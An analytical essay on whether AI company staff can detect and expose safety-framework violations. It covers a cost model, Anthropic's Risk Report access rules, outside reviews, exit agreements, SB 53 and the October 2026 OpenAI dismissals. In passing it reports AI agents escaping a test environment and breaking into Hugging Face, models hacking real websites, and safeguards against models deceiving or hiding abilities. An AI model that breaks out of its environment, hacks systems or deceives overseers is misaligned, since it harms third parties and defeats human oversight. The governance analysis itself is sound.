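Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 safety-minded staff. Each has a 20% chance of seeing the gap, and those who see it have a 1% chance of speaking out. Each is 3 percentage points more likely to leave, replacing one costs $3 million, and exposure would cost $500 million. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows change the number of staff and then the chance of seeing the gap.

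| Staff (n) | Chance of seeing the gap (v) | Chance of exposure (P) | Cost of departures | Expected cost of exposure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20% | 18% | $9 million | $91 million | $100 million |
| 400 | 20% | 55% | $36 million | $276 million | $312 million |
| 400 | 5% | 18% | $36 million | $91 million | $127 million |

In the first case, a ceremonial framework pays off only if it saves the developer more than about $100 million a year. Nearly all of that amount comes from the risk of exposure, even though 99% of the people who see the gap say nothing. Departures would cost as much only if q were about 30%. This estimate may undervalue departures, because a senior researcher who leaves can take a team along or delay a model, but it suggests that employees who quit silently do little to deter ceremony.

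The risk also accumulates. If the company faces a separate 18% chance of exposure every year, it has only about a 37% chance of keeping the gap hidden for five years. Its chance would be higher if the same people see the gap each year and have already decided to keep quiet.

With 400 staff the chance of exposure triples, but it falls back to 18% if each employee becomes a quarter as likely to see the gap. The chance depends roughly on the product of n, v and s, which is the number of people the company should expect to speak in a year. That product is 0.2 in both 18% cases. The last row overstates the cost of departures. People don't leave over a gap they can't see, so q should fall along with v, and if it falls by the same proportion, the total returns to about $100 million. Telling which of these changes has happened at real companies requires evidence on what staff can see and how the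 companies grew.

### Where the model could mislead

Employees don't learn about problems independently, since news of a skipped test may spread through the whole safety staff or stay with a few people. If there is a 20% chance that everyone finds out and otherwise nobody does, P is about 13% with 100 staff and just under 20% with 400, and it can't go above 20% however many people the company hires. The big increase in the second row of the table depends on each new employee adding a new chance to notice the gap, which may not happen if they all rely on the same internal announcements.

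Witnesses don't decide independently whether to speak, either. Each may hope that someone else will take the risk, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every witness wants the gap exposed, and speaking harms each of them 80% as much as exposure benefits them. A sole witness will speak, because nobody else can. When there are several, speaking and staying silent are equally attractive to each witness if there is an 80% chance that all the others stay silent. With two witnesses, each therefore stays silent with a probability of 80%, and the chance that at least one speaks is 36%. With twenty witnesses, that chance is about 21%. More witnesses make exposure less likely, which is the reverse of what the cost formula implies.

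One recent case doesn't fit this. Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Benton had meant to write about leaving at some point, and published sooner because of Coxon. Someone who only wanted the warning to come out could have left it to Coxon. Some people evidently want to speak for themselves, and a first speaker makes that easier for them. That wouldn't change P, the chance that anyone speaks at all, but several witnesses would probably do more damage than one, so L would rise. Employees who stay silent are harder to study. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. In the model, such employees have a low s and a low q.

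L isn't fixed. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, admits to thinking little of Coxon's resignation at first. It became a huge national story because it came soon after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benton attributes that attack to AI agents from OpenAI, so a competitor's accident accounted for much of the attention to a resignation at Anthropic. A company can't know in advance whether a complaint will come in a quiet month, so a cautious one might behave as if L were higher than its average.

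S will probably grow with revenue, since a month's delay costs more when a company is selling more. Suppose following the framework would cost a company 5% of its revenue. At $1 billion a year, S is $50 million, and with 100 staff ceremony doesn't pay. At $10 billion, S is $500 million, well above the $312 million that ceremony costs with 400 staff. Even if exposure were certain, ceremony would cost only $536 million, which S would exceed with a little more growth. But a larger company also has more customers and investors to lose. If L grew tenfold too, ceremony would cost nearly $2.8 billion, far more than S. The model therefore can't show that growth weakens the constraint without evidence on whether L grows as fast as S.

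The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker. If executives benefit from the saving and shareholders bear most of the loss, a framework can stay ceremonial even when this is bad for the company, much as the buyback plans Westphal and Zajac studied did.

A company can also change v and s. In the example with 400 staff, cutting each employee's chance of seeing the gap from 20% to 5% saves about $185 million a year, not counting the resignations it prevents. Restricting access to test results would cost far less, and a company could do it for respectable reasons such as protecting secrets.

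## How much can employees see?

Most people who work at an AI developer don't watch it carry out its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a framework and nearly everyone else. They write that customers and governments can't easily tell whether a company complies, and neither can senior managers, the board or "employees with limited visibility". A researcher who trains models may know little more than a journalist about how well a colleague tested whether those models could help someone make biological weapons.

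### Who has access to what

Anyone can read the public text of a framework. To judge whether the company follows it, an employee also needs test results, the reasoning behind release decisions and some knowledge of the security measures. Anthropic's published rules are specific enough to show who gets each kind of information.

The team that runs the tests sees the results first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current in December (Anthropic, 2026), the company's experts describe the results, the safeguards and the remaining risk in a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months with some passages removed, and gives staff a fuller version. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results.

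Employees who read a summary may not learn whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says it found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Readers of an internal report could have known about this, but only because someone had written it down there.

Fewer people see the reasoning behind a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision after reading the Risk Report and internal comments on it. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. Other staff get the report, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic doesn't promise them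 the comments, so an employee may never learn that a colleague objected.

Information about security is the most closely guarded. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to limit who could see sensitive material, such as training techniques, through several clearance levels and role-based permissions. The company had a good reason, since employees can steal or leak what they can see. Protecting a model's weights from theft is also one of the main promises of a safety framework, and a developer that takes that promise seriously will make it harder for staff to check whether it keeps the others.

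Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The logs should make it easier to prove that a test was skipped. They may also make employees nervous about opening files that aren't part of their job.

### From all regular staff to at least 200

Anthropic narrowed its staff's access to its Risk Reports in July 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from that February, had promised the final, unredacted reports to staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 promises them to "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)", and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version.

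Anthropic explains that some information may be "material to our risk assessment" and also too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows. This is a reasonable worry, and 200 people is still more than the entire staff of the agency where Tilcsik's budget analysts worked. But if the missing passages are material, employees who can't read them may reach the wrong conclusion about the risk. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200 or whether safety researchers must be included. The change matters little if the 200 include most of the people who would object to a gap, but it could matter a lot if they are mainly managers.

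Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise it needs one only if the report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't assess the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. As a check on that judgment, Anthropic's policy relies on the many employees with the full report, who "will be in a position to raise concerns".

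### Failures that staff missed

Access to documents helps only if someone has noticed the problem. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic's contractors exchanged messages with its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict from its February report. An employee who had read all of the February report would have seen only the more favourable verdict.

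Anthropic also ran a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

A company that mainly wanted to keep up appearances would have had little reason to publish either failure, so neither looks ceremonial. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic voluntarily revealed in the August report, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. But both cases suggest that a gap between policy and practice may not be obvious to insiders. Many staff would presumably have cared about a missing bioweapon filter. In the cost model, the chance that an employee sees a gap (v) can be low even when nobody is hiding anything.

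### Reporting a concern

An Anthropic employee who notices a problem can report it, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, document what it finds and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is well founded and involves a material safety risk, the company has to tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

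In early 2026 Anthropic also added a way to ask informally about a possible violation. This suits employees who see only part of what is happening, because they often have a question but aren't yet ready to make an accusation.

One weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer both receives reports and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An employee who thinks the company has read a clause too generously may be complaining about the officer's own reading. The employee can report to the other executive instead, and a complaint about the officer's conduct must go to a board member.

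Most developers have put less in writing. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether they included a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning something similar. The other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would look for gaps and would normally have access that other employees lack. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but an employee who consults the framework won't learn whom to approach.

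It is also hard to know whether staff trust the channels they have. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to publish how many reports it receives or to ask employees whether they would use the system. A year with no reports could mean that the company followed its framework, that nobody could see a violation, or that people saw one and kept quiet. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these cases by asking employees whether they know where to report a violation, whether they would report one, and whether they could recognise one.

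### Outside reviewers

Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent firm regularly check whether a developer follows its framework. Reviewers could combine information from teams that don't normally see each other's work. Employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they haven't mentioned to senior management. If the company gave its staff a lightly redacted copy of the findings, people on unrelated projects would learn much more than they could find out alone.

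Reviewers depend on what employees tell them, though, and Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that speaking won't change anything. They may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or that a record of a known danger could later help someone sue the company for negligence. Some also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people who shared a reward were dishonest as a group, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could work as a shared reward. Private interviews and anonymous reporting would help employees who are afraid to speak, but would probably do less to offset the financial incentive.

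A review can also be ceremonial. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the developer announces that a review took place without holding any release for the result. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about advanced AI, while firms that test AI models understand the technology but know little about checking compliance. Either may be lenient with a client it wants to keep. A more serious review would include staff interviews, internal records and technical systems, and would delay some releases until the company had fixed important failures.

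Anthropic promises a review about once a year, limited to whether it followed its main procedures. It has also let METR comment on its Risk Reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The policy promises ordinary employees less access than this, and gives them no right to see the internal review or have their questions answered.

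The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower and relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they would probably miss a filter that was switched off without the report's writers knowing.

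Access may be improving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. He had proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's employees don't all have the same access, so this could mean a lot or fairly little.

### Two clauses an insider might try to check

Anthropic's first RSP set a three-month interval between rounds of tests. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. An employee who knew the dates could have noticed the delay without expertise in biology or AI. The delay was still open to some dispute, because Anthropic considered its definition of the interval ambiguous. It clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

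The current policy has a much harder clause. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then "require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", and would delay development and deployment as needed until it had one or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Suppose it released such a model without delay, and an employee suspected a violation. The employee would have to establish several things:

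1. The model is highly capable. This means either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, they would have to improve about 81-fold. Someone then has to estimate how much of the increase is due to AI.
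2. There was clear evidence that competitors were behind. This depends on other companies' secrets.
3. The argument for safety wasn't strong. The policy gives no score that a strong argument has to reach.
4. Anthropic's leaders still believed they had a significant lead. Only they know what they believe.

Full access to Anthropic's files would help with the first and third, but might not settle any of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the clause applies and will have to use its judgement. No one can show that the company ignored a clause without first showing that the clause applied to the decision.

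The three-month rule was easy to follow, while following the other clause could mean Anthropic loses its lead. Two examples are too few to show a pattern, though Stelling and colleagues found similar hedging around pauses in most frameworks. Some burdensome safeguards are easy to check, at least for the people who run them. They can see whether a filter is on, for example. But an employee who finds it off can't necessarily call this a violation, because Anthropic's policy lets the company depart from the safeguards it has described as long as it tracks and reports the noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. The employee might have to wait months to find out whether the company would report this one.

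People can even disagree about how binding the whole document is. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic employees had described the RSP as an explicit commitment, while the company says it always meant the policy to be a living document.

### Why full access would not be enough

An employee who can read everything might find that the company has followed every clause of its framework. That would rule out a policy-practice gap, but there could still be a means-ends gap, because the safeguards may not work well enough. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews, which they propose, from adequacy reviews, which ask whether a framework and its safeguards are enough to control the risk. Adequacy reviews need evidence that often doesn't exist yet.

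Biological risk is an example. When it rewrote its RSP in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic sensibly applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but two biologists with all the data could still disagree about whether those safeguards were necessary or sufficient.

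The disagreement can be about the argument as well as the data. In its August report, Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Mowshowitz agreed that the overall risk from current models was low, but thought that addressing eight listed dangers gives little assurance about the ones nobody listed. If an Anthropic employee raised the same objection, the company could truthfully reply that it had followed its policy and that other qualified staff had read the same evidence and disagreed.

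## What may employees say, and what happens to those who speak?

An employee who sees a gap between a safety framework and the company's practice has to decide whether to tell anyone. Two kinds of contract affect that decision. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement bars a current or former employee from criticising the company, even if the criticism relies only on public facts. The evidence that a framework is ceremonial, such as a missing test result, will usually be confidential. So an employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call the framework empty but may not be free to reveal the evidence.

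### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. People who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle very powerful AI responsibly, and had refused to sign. He expected refusing to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

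Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that their vested equity was safe whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

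A clause like this can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Someone with $2 million in equity who saw only a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 for writing a critical blog post. The clause also applied to former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to speak because they can no longer be fired. And because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

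Besides cancelling equity, OpenAI could punish former employees by excluding them from the share sales it arranged. The company didn't trade on a stock exchange, so those employees would usually have no other way to turn their shares into cash. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on LessWrong that the company was removing them from its standard agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause existed. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some departing British staff from joining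 competitors for up to a year, though this restriction doesn't forbid criticism. Less is known about other developers, partly because outsiders can't easily find out about agreements that signatories aren't allowed to mention.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

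1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
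4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle matters most for exposing a ceremonial framework, because it is the only one that would let an employee show confidential evidence to the public. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would in practice decide when the other processes had failed, and a document about a model's dangerous abilities or weak security could help an attacker. As a safeguard, the letter said that employees should start with an adequate anonymous process if one exists. No leading developer is known to have adopted the fourth principle in full.

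The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. The next complaint still had to rely on existing law. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI workers had sent a seven-page letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to The Durango Herald, the letter accused the company of violating the Dodd-Frank Act, among other things. That law rewards people who report securities violations, and the SEC forbids companies to obstruct such reports. The workers said OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up any reward and to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected their right to make legally protected disclosures.

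Even if the workers were right, winning would have secured a fairly narrow freedom, because securities law mainly concerns investors. An employee who found that a biological risk test had never taken place would have had to argue that OpenAI had misled investors about it.

The complaint brought political attention. Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, 2024). In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz published, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had them too. That October, the company published its own policy on raising concerns.

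Together, these changes probably made former employees considerably more willing to criticise their companies. They did much less to protect current employees, who could still lose their jobs and be sued for breach of confidence if they disclosed a confidential test result.

### When breaking a framework breaks the law

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates the law. When safety frameworks were voluntary, skipping a test seldom broke any law, so employees who reported it were seldom protected. An employee might have argued that it violated another law, such as one against deceiving customers, but a court might not have agreed.

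The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed this in January 2026 for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow their frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that ignores a burdensome clause while still presenting it as in force now risks violating both requirements.

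The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general whistleblower law covers violations of SB 53. Any employee of a company subject to SB 53, including one who doesn't work on safety, can therefore report a breach of the company's framework to the government and be protected from retaliation.

A company can still drop a clause from its safety framework before the clause binds it. If the company materially changes the framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't forbid weakening the framework. Vague wording can also help the company, as a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed in February 2026.

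Altman had said that this coding model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. It had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. California's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation.

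The law would have protected an OpenAI employee who reported the same suspicion to the attorney general, even if the suspicion was wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. A plausible reading of an ambiguous clause may well be enough. Ambiguity therefore makes it harder to punish a company, but it doesn't necessarily remove protection from the person who reports the company. This may not reassure a nervous employee much, because a court would decide whether the belief was reasonable only after the employee had taken the risk of reporting it.

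### Whom the law protects

Some employees may also report dangers even when no law has been broken. SB 53 protects such reports by "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition could cover only a small safety team or everyone who works on information security. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the courts may have to decide.

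The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however large. Few researchers could say with confidence whether a weak safeguard puts 40 people at risk or 60, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

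The law's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test their models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments removed contractors from these protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Independent evaluators such as METR aren't protected from retaliation either, so a company could respond to an unwelcome report by ending their access.

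SB 53 protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists, independent researchers or the general public. A developer may not use a contract to prevent protected reports. It must also tell staff about their rights every year and have them acknowledge the notice, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) sets out.

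This limits how much the law can raise the cost of a ceremonial framework. In the cost model, exposure is expensive because customers, investors and officials learn of the gap. But a report to the attorney general is exempt from California's public records law. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, while exposure cost the hypothetical company $500 million. The law therefore gives employees the most protection for the kind of report that may cost the company least. That cost would rise sharply if the attorney general sued, because a lawsuit would make the accusation public.

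The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for a large developer. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages and legal fees, and the burden of proof is unusually favorable to the employee. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Covered employees can use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires if they report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion and is then identified may have no claim under SB 53.

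European law is broader about who can speak and to whom. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to violations of the act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go to the press after the authorities fail to act on a report in time. They can go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities wouldn't deal with the problem. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

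The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Breaking a safety framework doesn't automatically violate this duty, but it could be good evidence of a violation. The main limitation of the EU's whistleblower directive is that many of the relevant employees work in California. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would struggle to use European law to get their job back if fired for it.

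The US has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no 50-casualty threshold.

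Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection. In a December 2025 coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups opposed any federal measure that would override state AI laws, because of the threat to whistleblowers inside AI companies. If such a measure removed the duty to comply with a published framework, breaking one could again be legal, and California's general whistleblower law would no longer cover a report about it.

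### The dismissals of October 2026

The best-known recent dispute over what safety staff may say concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dispute didn't involve a report to a regulator. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

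Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for that investigation. A colleague, Mikita Balesni, also worked on it and on the company's commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what they are doing. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the letter the three later wrote credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which more than a thousand AI company employees used in their July petition.

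The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken its trust.

A week later, on 8 October, the three published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to host independent auditors, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those outside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. They also denied being the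 source for The Information's 1 September article about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Press accounts of the letter don't mention the three accusing OpenAI of breaking its safety framework.

Each of them described a different conversation about the reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason orally: the way he had communicated with METR. It didn't say what he had done wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
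- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He called the stated reason a pretext and believed that OpenAI had really fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
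- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't done so.

OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses people for that. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

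In other respects OpenAI was conciliatory. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In its public statement, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

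Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid. A company can also enforce a real rule selectively, overlooking the same conduct in people who cause it less trouble. To tell these possibilities apart, outsiders would need the policies, the messages and emails in question, and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

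So it isn't established whether any of the three broke a policy, how serious any breach was, or whether their views on safety influenced the decision. The three had just lost their jobs when they gave their accounts, and nobody has published a written record of what OpenAI told them. OpenAI's account is too general to check. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since employers often avoid discussing personnel investigations in detail, and a detailed answer might reveal the information it wanted to protect. But it could at least have given the three a written explanation, and if Korbak's description is right, it didn't.

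No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter since. OpenAI's relationship with outside evaluators is easier to observe. If the company gave METR or a comparable group lasting access, that would ease the researchers' worry about why it fired them, although it might have done so because of the bad publicity.

SB 53 might not help the three much even if everything they say is true. A message to METR isn't a report to the attorney general or a manager, so they would probably need to show that they had also raised a catastrophic risk or a legal violation through a protected route, and that OpenAI dismissed them partly for doing so. Advocating outside audits doesn't obviously count as raising either.

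### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety-minded researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the alignment team and was close to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Little is known about Izmailov's account of events.

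Aschenbrenner gave his own account in June 2024. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. He said the company warned him for this, and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for very powerful AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns about security but that they hadn't led to his departure. Mowshowitz, discussing the case that month in *OpenAI #8*, noted that the details came from Aschenbrenner.

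This case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men had shared material with outside safety researchers, both said they had taken out the sensitive parts, and both times the company denied that their concerns were the reason. OpenAI may be using information rules to remove critics, or people who care about safety may talk more to outside researchers and so break those rules more often. Two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right unless we also know how many other employees shared similar documents and what happened to them.

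Aschenbrenner took about two months to tell his story and did so alone, whereas the three researchers in 2026 answered together within about a week. The company replied the next day. The Hugging Face break-in had already drawn public attention to OpenAI, so L in the cost model was higher in 2026.

Dismissals that don't involve a leak can raise the same question. In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. The executive called this "absolutely false".

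### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Employees still at OpenAI know little more than the public about why these people lost their jobs, and this may matter more than whether the company was right. If OpenAI had said which document someone sent and which rule that broke, colleagues could avoid doing the same and otherwise carry on. A vague accusation gives a cautious person reason to avoid anything similar, including conversations with evaluators that the company wants them to have. A dismissal can therefore discourage people from speaking even if it was fair. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude that they "could be next, without being told why".

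In the cost model's hypothetical company with 100 safety-minded staff, dismissals that halved each witness's chance of speaking would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 18% to just under 10%, and its expected cost from $91 million to about $48 million. These figures are rough, and nobody has measured the real effect. The three researchers say that former colleagues are afraid to speak, but they may have heard mainly from the most worried.

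Dismissals can also make employees less likely to notice problems. People often learn about problems in casual conversation, or when an outsider asks why a number is missing. If staff become more guarded with evaluators and with each other, they are likely to have fewer of these conversations.

But people who have lost their jobs have less reason to keep quiet. The three former OpenAI researchers reached a far larger audience with their October letter than they would have through an internal complaint. They could publish it partly because OpenAI's exit terms changed in 2024. Under the old terms, anyone who signed them would have had to choose between publishing such a letter and keeping their equity.

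For employees who stay, the attorney general may now be the safest person outside the company to tell. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should make it easier to judge whether employees will use this route.

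## What have resignations and staff protests changed?

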